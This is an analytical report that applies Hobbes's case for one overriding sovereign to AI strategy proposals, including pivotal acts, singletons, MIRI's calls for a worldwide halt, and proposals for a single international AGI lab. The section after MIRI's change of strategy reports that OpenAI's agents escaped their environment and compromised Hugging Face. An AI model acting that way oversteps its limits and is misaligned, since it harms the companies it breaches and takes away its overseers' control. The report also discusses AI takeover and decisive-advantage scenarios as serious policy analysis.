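# Hobbesian reasoning in AI strategy proposals from 2023 to 2026

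## Hobbes's argument and the premises it needs when applied to AI

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, as the English Civil War was ending. He argued that people who can destroy one another are safer under one power strong enough to compel them all than under no such power. Leviathan was his name for the sovereign state, and later writers use the word for any authority with overriding coercive power.

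Between 2023 and 2026, several writers made arguments of the same form about AI. They held that advanced AI is too dangerous to leave in many hands and that one authority should control it for security. They disagreed about who that authority should be: a single international laboratory, the US government, a coalition of democracies, or a group of states with the power to halt everyone's research. Not all of them name Hobbes.

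Four terms recur in the debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do now. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals combined. Much of the argument is about whether the first owner of an AGI would have one.

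### The argument in *Leviathan*

Hobbes asks how people would live with no government, a condition philosophers call the state of nature. His answer, in chapter XIII of *Leviathan*, starts from the premise that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger or quicker than others, but even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others who feel the same danger. He also thinks people are roughly equal in practical wisdom, but his argument depends mainly on the fact that anyone can be killed.

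Hobbes argues that people with equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want a thing that only one can have become enemies. Someone who farms and builds on a good piece of land must expect a group to come and take it, perhaps along with his life, and that group must expect the same from the next one. Since waiting is dangerous, he thinks the most reasonable defence is "anticipation", which means mastering other people by force or trickery until nobody left is strong enough to be a threat. He adds a point that matters a good deal for AI, which is that some people enjoy conquest for its own sake and carry it further than their safety requires. Even if they are a minority, people who would happily live within modest limits must then try to master others too, because they cannot survive for long on defence alone.

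Hobbes names three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes people attack for gain; diffidence (his word for distrust), which makes them attack for safety; and glory, which makes them attack for reputation. Distrust is the most troubling because it can lead people to fight even when they want nothing from each other. His definition of war includes periods when nobody is fighting but everybody knows that others are ready to, just as a spell of bad weather includes dry hours. Nobody farms, trades, builds or studies under such conditions, because nobody can count on keeping the results. Hobbes does not believe that the whole world ever lived this way. As evidence for his account, he points to civil wars and to his own readers, who lock their chests against their servants even though they have laws and armed officers to protect them.

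In chapter XIV of *Leviathan*, Hobbes holds that a reasonable person would give up the right to do as he likes, provided that others give it up too. Anyone who gives it up alone becomes prey to the rest. If two people agree to act in turn, whoever goes first has no assurance that the other will follow, and so betrays himself to an enemy. The first can safely begin if a power over both of them can punish the second for not following. Hobbes lets a party back out only if something new makes him suspicious, since a fear that did not stop him from promising cannot excuse him from performing.

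Chapter XVII, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, contains Hobbes's famous summary of the argument, that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Hobbes also explains there why arrangements short of a lasting common power fail. A small alliance fails because a slight addition to the other side can give it the advantage, which invites attack. A large crowd fails if its members each follow their own judgment, because they get in one another's way. An alliance for a single war fails after victory, because its members no longer have a common enemy and turn on each other.

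The remaining option is for everyone to give their power to one person or assembly and treat its decisions as their own. People can do this by agreement, which Hobbes calls "institution". A conqueror can also bring it about by sparing those who submit, which he calls "acquisition". In AI strategy, treaties are a version of institution. Acquisition resembles a pivotal act, which is one action taken with advanced AI that permanently stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

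The resulting sovereign has nearly unlimited power. In chapter XVIII, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, the subjects make their agreement with one another and the sovereign is not a party to it, so he cannot break it and they cannot lawfully punish or depose him. He commands the army, judges disputes, raises taxes and decides who examines books before publication. Hobbes rejects any conditions on this power because, if ruler and subjects disagreed about whether the ruler had kept them, there would be no judge above both and the dispute would again be settled by force.

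Hobbes anticipates the objection that people under such a ruler may be miserable. He replies that the worst any form of government can do to the people in general is "scarce sensible" beside the horrors of civil war. He also argues that rulers gain nothing from weakening their subjects, because a ruler's own strength consists in theirs.

John Locke, in *Two Treatises of Government*, objected that an absolute ruler answers to no common judge and therefore remains in the state of nature towards his subjects, with far more power to hurt them than any neighbour had. He compared accepting such a ruler to guarding against polecats and foxes and then feeling safe among lions.

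### Why Hobbes stopped at the state

Hobbes saw that his argument had an awkward implication for kings, who also have no power above them. In chapter XIII, he compares them to gladiators with their weapons pointed and eyes fixed on one another, and notes that they keep forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in neighboring kingdoms. If individuals in that position need a sovereign, kings would seem to need one too.

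Hobbes does not draw that conclusion. He says that sovereigns in their posture of war still protect their subjects' industry, so the misery that individuals suffer without law does not follow. According to The National Interest's *What Hobbes Really Said*, he never treated individuals and states as strictly parallel, because people who have a state face less threat to their lives and so have less motive to threaten foreigners. Silviya Lechner, in *What Hobbes really thought about war*, likewise argues that international relations theorists have exaggerated the parallel.

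Anyone making a Hobbesian argument for global control of AI therefore has to explain why this exemption no longer holds. An obvious explanation would be that AI could let a small group or a hostile government kill millions of people inside another country. That country's army and borders would then no longer protect its people, and states would be about as exposed as Hobbes's individuals. Without some such claim, Hobbes's own text supports leaving states as they are.

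### Vulnerable worlds and singletons

AI writers most often draw on the version of that claim in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody knows how to put a ball back. His main example is an imagined history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and Bostrom attributes this to luck.

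The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
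- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as 15% of the world's people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

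Two of Bostrom's types of vulnerability follow Hobbes closely. In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that the "apocalyptic residual", the few people willing to cause it, can do so. This extends Hobbes's point that the weakest can kill the strongest. In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating, as when whichever side launches its missiles first survives. This matches what Hobbes calls anticipation, or acting first against a possible threat. Bostrom puts AI in this second category in an endnote, where he says a race to superintelligence could force the leading developer to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who takes greater risks.

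Bostrom's general remedy has two parts. Inside each country, police would need to intercept almost anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction. He imagines everyone wearing a necklace of cameras and microphones that AI monitors in real time, and estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Between countries, some institution would need the power to make every state comply, because one state that refused to watch its citizens could expose everyone else. Under his hypothesis, a superpower dominant enough to impose order in an emergency would be sufficient. Bostrom also thinks that waiting for the danger to become obvious may not work, since these systems take years to build and there could be only days of warning.

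Bostrom stops short of arguing for world government. He treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, says almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance and central control because he takes them to be well known, and does not say whether the benefits outweigh them. Whether destruction is getting easier is also disputed. The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that nobody had shown him a data series in which small groups become able to do more damage over time, whether with guns, germs, planes or hacking. He also worried that extreme and unlikely cases are a bad basis for policy. His objection does not tell us what AI will do, but it is fair to ask for such data from people who claim there is a trend.

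Such an argument leads to what Bostrom (2005) called a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine would count. Even a moral code that everyone found it in their interest to follow and enforce might count, though this case is the furthest from Hobbes. All of these could solve global coordination problems such as arms races. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, and he listed a single agency with a decisive lead in AI as one possible route.

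When one state goes bad, others can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better way to live. A bad singleton, a single authority over the whole world, would have no outside rivals to do any of this, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. Hobbes never had to defend a power like that, because his sovereign, which he called a "mortal god", had rivals across the border.

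### The six premises

A writer who bases an AI proposal on Hobbes's argument needs roughly the following six premises. The labels are for analysis in this report, and neither Hobbes nor most of the AI writers use them.

| Premise | What it asserts about AI | The step in Hobbes that it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The ability to cause catastrophe with AI will reach many actors unless someone stops it | The weakest can kill the strongest |
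| Offence | Attack with AI will outpace defence, so one reckless or malicious actor is enough | Nobody survives for long by defence alone |
| Enforcement | Agreements to hold back fail unless some power can compel compliance | Whoever performs first betrays himself |
| Transition | The controlling power can come into being without causing the war or race it should prevent | People can leave the state of nature, by agreement or by conquest |
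| Competence | The controlling power can itself keep the AI safe and secure | The sovereign can in fact protect those who submit |
| Abuse | Misrule by the controlling power is less likely or less bad than the danger it removes, or someone can restrain it | Even a bad government is better than civil war |

The premises about spread, offence and enforcement together imply that the present arrangement is dangerous, but not that a monopoly would be better. A reader can therefore accept all three and still reject every existing proposal.

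The offence premise may hold only for a time. Bostrom notes that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes good and cheap enough, so the world might need a controlling power for only some years, though that power might not step down. The historical evidence on enforcement is mixed. Bostrom points out that decades of effort produced only limited nuclear disarmament, though both superpowers accepted that the threat was real. But he also credits treaties with helping to keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. The Montreal Protocol, an agreement to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, worked without a world sovereign. The nuclear case is the closer comparison for AI if the first to cheat gains a decisive strategic advantage, and the ozone case is closer if cheating gains little.

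Hobbes's own reasoning makes the transition a problem for his followers. If distrust makes it reasonable to strike first, a government that sees a rival about to gain control of superintelligence has a strong reason to strike while it still can. Hobbes also held, in chapter XIV of *Leviathan*, that nobody can give up the right to resist someone who comes to kill or imprison him, so a promise not to resist would not be binding. Bostrom warned in 2005 about the costs of creating a singleton by force while others still have significant power.

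Hobbes had little need to discuss competence because his sovereign required only soldiers, courts and money, but the owner of a superintelligence needs a technique for controlling it. If nobody has that technique, a monopoly concentrates the danger in one place without removing it.

The abuse premise has probably changed most since 1651. Hobbes's comparison with civil war can still be made, but his point about incentives assumes that a ruler needs healthy and productive subjects. Bostrom raises the possibility that an AI police force could suppress any resistance while robots replace human workers, which would remove much of what restrains a murderous ruler. He adds that in many scenarios the same technology would also weaken the motive to kill, since a ruler so secure and rich could afford to keep everyone comfortable. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the ruler's goodwill.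 Writers who hope to restrain the ruler rather than trust it have to reject Hobbes's claim that sovereignty cannot be conditional. Some of them look to what Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the narrow corridor, the range in which state and society are both strong enough for liberty to last.

### An example with invented numbers

A small calculation illustrates how the premises trade off. Its numbers are all invented and are not estimates of real risk.

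Suppose five developers each run a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe in any given year, and the risks are independent. Over ten years that makes fifty chances for something to go wrong, so the probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

With one developer, at the same 2% a year, it is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%.

The Hobbesian argument is most persuasive when it draws on Bostrom's observation that if many actors each have some independent chance of taking a step, the probability that somebody takes it approaches one as their number grows.

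A monopolist who gets through the ten years without a catastrophe may still misrule. Let *m* be the chance of misrule in that case, and count misrule as exactly as bad as catastrophe. Monopoly is the better bet as long as

(1 − *m*) × 0.98^10 > 0.98^50, which means *m* < 1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55%.

The forty in the exponent is the number of developer-years that monopoly removes. On these assumptions, the world should accept even a monopolist that is slightly more likely than not to become a tyrant if it avoids catastrophe, but this result depends heavily on the assumptions.

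If misrule is twice as bad as catastrophe, perhaps because it never ends, the limit on *m* falls to about 28%. If misrule keeps its original weight but setting up the monopoly carries a 30% chance of a war as bad as the catastrophe, the limit is about 36%. The monopolist's competence also matters, because a monopolist who ran a yearly risk of catastrophe above 9.6% would do worse than the five developers together, even with no chance of misrule.

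The most important premise is that developers fail independently. If the 2% yearly risk comes from a hidden flaw in a training method that all five developers use, then in any year either all of them fail or none does. The ten-year risk with five developers is then 18%, the same as with one, so monopoly has no advantage and any chance of misrule makes it the worse choice. Bostrom calls dangers like this Type-0 vulnerabilities, where a technology carries a hidden risk and even well-coordinated people would go ahead by mistake. In a mixed case, with a 1% yearly risk from the shared flaw and a separate 1% for each developer, the ten-year risk is about 45% with five developers and 18% with one, and the limit on *m* is about 33%.

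One kind of shared cause has the opposite effect. If developers cut corners because they are racing one another, monopoly removes that cause, and the remaining developer's risk might fall well below 2% because it can take another year to test. But it also has no rivals to find the flaws it missed.

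## 2022 to 2024: Stopping all rivals with one decisive act

The most direct way to get from many AI developers to one is for the first one that succeeds to disable the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case that survival depends on something like this. In 2000 he co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he was one of the first people to work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do reliably what its makers intend. In his argument, a small group of engineers with an AI compels everyone else, rather than a state or a treaty, and in principle they need the AI only long enough to do one thing.

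### What counts as a pivotal act

The term "pivotal act" has a stricter definition than its usual use suggests. *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site that hosted much of Yudkowsky's writing on alignment, applies it to actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The long time horizon is meant to keep people from stretching the term. Someone with a modest project can nearly always argue that it helps indirectly, for instance that preventing unemployment among truck drivers would make countries friendlier and an AI arms race less likely. The definition excludes such projects, as well as curing cancer.

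The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for disastrous. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops it. A card that turns the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal. The analogy is close to Bostrom's urn, except that the players can change what is left to draw.

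Some of the entry's examples involve no force. In one, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as simulations at 10,000 times normal speed, giving each about 27 years of thinking per day to spend on alignment. Making people much more intelligent would also count. But the list includes preventing "the origin of all hostile superintelligences", and people arguing about strategy usually mean this when they say "pivotal act". A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies appears only as a borderline case.

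### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Points 4 to 7 contain the case for a pivotal act.

Yudkowsky's argument begins with the premise that the ability to build dangerous AI will spread. GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He supposes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it, followed by weaker and weaker ones. If all the large developers agreed to hold back, they would only delay this, unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

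He argues that a developer therefore gains little by making only its own system safe. If it builds something safe but weak, a careless rival destroys the world a few months later. His usual example of the rival is Facebook AI Research, part of the company now called Meta, whose leaders he thought disdainful of safety. He compares the weak system to a sponge, which is also safe and also does nothing to stop Facebook. He concludes that while only one or a few groups have AGI, someone has to use it to prevent everyone else from building an unaligned one.

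The example he usually gives is "burn all GPUs", which he imagines nanomachines doing. He says he does not advocate it and that aligning an AI to do it would be needlessly difficult. He calls it a "mild overestimate" of the power required. He chose it because every real candidate he knew of was outside the range of acceptable political discussion, and he wanted one he could honestly disown. Anyone with a proposal for aligning AI can also use the example as a test, by asking whether the proposal would still work on a system able to shut down all the world's GPUs.

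Yudkowsky argued that no AI weak enough to be harmless could stop all rivals. If one could, people could probably work out how to do it themselves, and they have not. He concluded that the system must be capable of killing everyone, and that its makers must ensure on the first try that it doesn't. He said he would accept an AGI that performed the task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thought researchers were not on course to achieve even that.

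*AGI Ruin* gives a condition for survival and reasons to think that nobody can meet it, so it is hard to read as advice to any existing lab.

### The premises it needs

The argument needs all six premises but does not support them equally. Yudkowsky states the spread and offence premises outright, although in his version a developer can cause destruction without wanting to, simply by failing at alignment. His enforcement premise is stronger than Hobbes's. Hobbes feared that people would break their agreements, whereas Yudkowsky thinks an agreement among the powerful fails even if they all keep it, because outsiders catch up. He insists on the competence premise but denies that anyone satisfies it. The transition premise requires the group to act before governments or rivals can stop it. Yudkowsky gives the abuse premise the least attention, and in points 4 to 7 he does not explain what would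 restrain the people in charge of such a machine after they had used it.

Stopping rivals by burning their chips is sovereignty by acquisition, with even less consent than in Hobbes's version, where the people a conqueror spares at least promise to obey him. The rivals would have made no such promise and could build more chips, so someone would have to monitor the chip factories indefinitely. The single act would therefore lead to a standing authority, or what Bostrom calls a singleton.

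### Critch: the plan itself does damage

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had argued against the idea in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, published in April 2022, two months before *AGI Ruin*. It answers an argument he had heard from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious. Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably end in disaster. But he denies that the first group should therefore build weapons to use against everyone else's hardware.

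His main concern is that the plan would worsen the dangerous competition it is meant to end during the years before anyone can carry it out. A lab with this intention has to hire people who are willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and other institutions will not want to work with it. As it grows, colleagues will start to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. Staff who leave will tell others about it, and rival developers, fearing for their property and perhaps their lives, will race harder and take more risks. If the lab does get a powerful tool, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut the lab down or defend themselves. Hobbes called this kind of preemption anticipation.

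Critch thinks humanity should develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, as long as AGI developers are not the ones planning to build them. He also proposes that labs show surprising capabilities to influential outsiders before AGI arrives, so that those outsiders help bring in regulation.

Defenders of the pivotal act mostly doubted that the outsiders would help. In the comments on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth raised the example of gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and Yudkowsky told Critch to get it banned. If the COVID-19 pandemic had not led governments to ban such research, a demonstration by an AI lab might not achieve much either. The comparison is imperfect, since nobody had established that the research caused the pandemic, but it is a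 reasonable challenge to someone relying on governments to respond to evidence. Another commenter wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and thought the main disagreement was about whether anyone could persuade global institutions to act.

In June 2022, Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* replied to *AGI Ruin*. Critch agreed that no weak pivotal act exists but drew the opposite lesson, that no single actor should attempt a pivotal act because the attempt is so dangerous for any one actor. Instead, many states and companies could each contribute a part. He imagined an "AI immune system" with much better computer security and a network of pulse emitters that shut down any equipment apparently running a rogue AI.

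Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are. His reply works well against the abuse premise, because a network that can destroy any computer on Earth is a Leviathan no matter how many governments built it. It is weaker against Critch's point about the transition, because states that build and inspect the system together, one piece at a time, have less reason to attack one another than states that discover a private lab's plan to disarm them.

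Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, welcomed the search for less destructive options, including processes, but opposed ruling out single acts in advance. He expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones to begin with, and thought each additional participant would delay them further. He also argued that an option less likely to cause a disaster is not necessarily less likely to be followed by one. For example, when the US drug regulator restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it prevented some harm from the tests themselves, but he thought the lack of testing did much more harm.

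### Christiano: many small contributions

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) in the same month. He shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism, including the views that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity and that governments might respond in a totally unproductive way. But he considers the search for one decisive act misguided. He argues that aligned AI systems could speed up alignment research, convincingly demonstrate the danger of unaligned ones, and use up the "free energy", meaning the opportunities an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Together these could greatly reduce the risk without any one of them being pivotal.

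Whether small contributions are enough depends on how the risk changes over time. As a hypothetical example, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% a year, and improvements cut it to 5% a year and then stop. The total chance over fifty years falls only from more than 99% to about 92%. This is like Arbital's deck of cards, where someone keeps dealing until an ace appears. If improvements instead continue, so that the risk is 10% in the first year and shrinks by a third every year after that, the total chance of catastrophe is about 27%, however long the future lasts, and no single year's improvement has to be pivotal.

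Christiano expects something like the second case because he thinks AI will improve gradually and systems will become useful for alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous. Yudkowsky expects many of the worst alignment problems to appear only at dangerous levels of capability. Even if progress is gradual, systems could become dangerous before they become useful. Less careful projects might also overtake a safe one, because safety work takes time. This problem came up in the discussion of Critch's first essay, where a commenter suggested that a safe leading project could protect people through better defences and deterrence, then withdrew the comment.

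Christiano's other objection is political. A lab with a decisive strategic advantage could use it to restrict powerful computers, but it could just as easily "arbitrarily dictate a new world order", and existing states would be right to see the lab as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how effectively they would respond. He also thinks that preferring this route to ordinary policy work requires extreme confidence about how governments behave. A policy success on this scale would be historically unusual, but Christiano gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival. This is a strong argument against Yudkowsky because he thinks his own preferred plan will almost certainly fail.

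### MIRI turns to governments

Within two years MIRI had changed its strategy in roughly this way. Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), written as he took over as chief executive, says that the institute had until recently put much more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI than in an international agreement. MIRI's confidence in technical work had been falling for some time. In 2020 Nate Soares, another of its leaders, wrote that the research programme it began in 2017 had "largely failed".

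The public response to ChatGPT and GPT-4 then surprised MIRI. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME, which called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI decided to put policy and communications ahead of research, to get major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Failing that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose a halt later. Bourgon thought these efforts very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan. A dissenting note in the same document argues that MIRI would do more good by doing research and influencing decision makers at the labs.

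MIRI's statements soon became blunter. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024), Gretta Duleba wrote that the objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In December, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments made an international effort to suspend the research.

The new strategy has much in common with the old one. *AGI Ruin* claimed that restraint only buys time, but made one exception, for a worldwide halt. Yudkowsky and Soares hoped that people would use a halt to enhance human intelligence and then leave alignment to the smarter people this produced, and intelligence enhancement is on Arbital's list of pivotal acts. The main change is that governments acting by agreement, rather than a lab acting alone, would compel others to stop. In Hobbes's terms, this is a move from sovereignty by acquisition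 to sovereignty by institution. The competence premise becomes much easier to satisfy, since a government can close a data centre without an aligned superintelligence. The enforcement premise becomes harder to satisfy, because the agreement has to hold for as long as the halt is needed.

MIRI's experience also gives some support to Critch's prediction that demonstrations of AI would win over outsiders. Bourgon says the demonstrations had made senators and the public take the danger more seriously, though that is still far from a ban.

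### The idea after MIRI's change of strategy

Some writers continued to defend the concept. In *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, Johannes C. Mayer (2023) complained that many people took the term to mean using AGI to take over the world, and he gave an example with no central control. His reading matches Arbital's definition. Critch's first essay and Christiano's political objection are about labs that would forcibly stop other developers, so they do not apply to the peaceful examples, but Christiano's doubt that any single act needs to be pivotal does.

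Later critics concentrated on what governments would do. In 2025 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reasoned in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that countries facing a rival's superintelligence might consider preventive action, up to outright war, because waiting could leave them unable to act at all. In 2026 a pseudonymous writer, testdrivenzen, argued in *AI researchers don't understand the state* that many researchers still relied on a pivotal act without saying so. They join the company they trust most and try to help it win the race, but a win protects nobody unless the company then stops everyone else. That would require gaining control of every government on Earth, and the writer asks why governments would allow it. By then the US government had already begun to intervene in the release of frontier models without a law authorising it, as Transformer reported in *Government control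 of AI has begun*, so a lab could hardly count on officials failing to notice a much larger step.

The competence premise also looked weak in 2026. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The month before, OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development. A pivotal act would require a lab to let a far more capable system interfere with computers worldwide, and to be confident that it would do nothing else.

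## 2023: One international laboratory with a monopoly on AGI

Governments might try to stop a company from carrying out a pivotal act. In 2023 several writers proposed that governments create the monopoly themselves by moving the most advanced AI research out of companies and into one shared laboratory. Nobody would need to destroy a rival's chips, because the law would already forbid the rival to use them for such research. But states would have to agree to this before anyone had an AI powerful enough to compel them.

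### Hogarth's Island

Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, brought the idea to a wide audience in April 2023 with a Financial Times essay, "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He proposed an "Island", a single secure facility, isolated from the outside world, where researchers would try to build AGI. In July, *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce*, written by Andrea Miotti for the AI company Conjecture, urged the British government to lead the creation of a similar "CERN for AI", a reference to the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of mostly European states fund jointly. Research on powerful autonomous systems would leave private firms and continue under multinational supervision.

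CERN is a good model for sharing costs but not for a monopoly, since its members never forbade anyone else to build a particle accelerator. A shared AI laboratory that allowed competitors would not stop a careless one, which was Yudkowsky's objection to AI that is safe but weak. The Island therefore depends on a ban on AGI development everywhere else, which is much harder to arrange than the laboratory itself.

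In June 2023 the British government gave Hogarth a chance to influence policy by making him chair of its new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and then, in February 2025, the AI Security Institute, according to the UK government's list of *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. Its job was safety research, and companies went on building the models. Britain could hardly have created the Island alone, because most of the leading developers were American.

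### The Multinational AGI Consortium

In October 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a design for such an institution in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They argue that testing AI after companies have trained it may be too late, because a model may gain abilities rapidly during training. They conclude that someone has to watch development constantly and be able to abort a training run, and that this requires one central facility and a ban on comparable work elsewhere.

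That conclusion goes further than the problem requires. Inspectors with the power to stop a training run could instead work in five companies' data centres. A monopoly is needed only if the inspectors could not monitor every site, or if competition would push the companies to cut corners despite the inspections. Hausenloy and colleagues believe something like the second. They expect unsafe systems to win in a competitive market, because connecting a model to the internet and giving it more computing power makes it both more useful to customers and more dangerous.

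They give the consortium four features: it would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

**Exclusive.** Only the consortium could lawfully train models above a set amount of computing power. Member states would order cloud providers, which rent out computing power, to block larger training runs by anyone else. According to the paper, this would need no new monitoring inside each country, since providers already track the size of their customers' runs. Members would check one another's enforcement. To make the ban last, members would also have to control advanced chips, which in 2023 most companies could buy and nobody tracked. They could keep a directory of chips, and would refuse to export chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

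This would probably work well against a start-up that rents its computers. It is less convincing for Google, which is both a cloud provider and a frontier lab, and it gives little control over a government that runs its own data centre.

The laboratory would focus on safety, starting with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and looking for designs that people can understand and whose abilities have known limits. It would build more capable systems only after proving these safe. If it could not find a proof, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for such designs. They also warn that partial success could be dangerous, because a leaked method for getting the same ability out of a smaller opaque model could make the largest existing models much more powerful. They would therefore vet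 the laboratory's research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

For security, the laboratory would be in a neutral place, with its computers cut off from the internet. Staff would know only what their own work required, accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for revealing secrets. The proposal's precedent is the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak under strict secrecy. It is an awkward one because the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union while working on the project. A laboratory with a monopoly on AGI would be at least as attractive a target for spies.

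**Collective.** A treaty would create the consortium, perhaps with the United States and China as sponsors, and any country could join. Members would share the benefits. Under the proposal, these would begin with scientific results from specialised systems like AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A cure for cancer, for example, would cost little to share once found, so access to it would be a good reason to join. General-purpose systems would come later, if the laboratory judged them safe enough, and members would then have to divide much larger economic gains. Because openness conflicts with security, the proposal would include many countries in the ban but allow only a few people to do the research.

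Most AI work would remain legal, and the paper gives medical imaging and fraud detection as examples. Models below the limit would stay available even though people can misuse them. The paper describes these systems as largely controllable because humans supervise what they do. That fairly described most AI products in 2023, but it makes the safety of everything below the limit depend on how people choose to use it.

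Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave aside political feasibility and the laws a ban would need. They suggest only that the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced AI development could impose national bans first, which could lead to a treaty. They offer MAGIC as one possible scenario.

### A partnership without a monopoly

Three months earlier, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues had considered a joint frontier project in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), but they were much less sure about it. Their group included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They cite Hogarth's essay among the proposals for international collaboration, but their "Frontier AI Collaborative" would be a public-private partnership that might buy access to companies' models or pay for new ones, rather than replace the companies.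 They compare it with Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries, and with bodies that hold dangerous technology, including the Atomic Development Authority that the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan after the Second World War.

The Collaborative could bring AI to countries that the market serves badly. It could also give a broad group of states legitimate access to powerful AI, a purpose that Ho and colleagues call more speculative. Access could be a reward for accepting strict regulation. A neutral coalition with good technology might also calm a race, since a country that fell behind would lose less. And experts could use the Collaborative's systems to study new threats early, repair security holes in critical infrastructure and detect other systems that had gone wrong. Ho and colleagues think this would be especially useful if training became so cheap that dangerous models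 were widespread. MAGIC would respond to the same prospect by lowering the legal limit, rather than preparing for that limit to fail as the Collaborative would.

Ho and colleagues' main doubt about the Collaborative is that its own technology could be dangerous. A system able to protect the world against dangerous AI would probably be adapted from a very capable general model, and a thief could adapt it for other uses. Giving many countries control of such systems would spread the danger, but giving control to only a few would take away much of the Collaborative's legitimacy. Ho and colleagues leave open whether a balance exists. They add that the Collaborative may have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, which would leave out some of the states whose cooperation matters most.

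They also describe a separate "AI Safety Project", modeled on CERN, which would do safety research and leave others to build frontier systems. It could recruit people who do not currently work on safety, but companies might refuse it access to their best models, and it might draw safety researchers away from where the dangerous systems are. The Island would avoid both problems by putting safety researchers and frontier developers in the same building.

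### Who would enforce the monopoly

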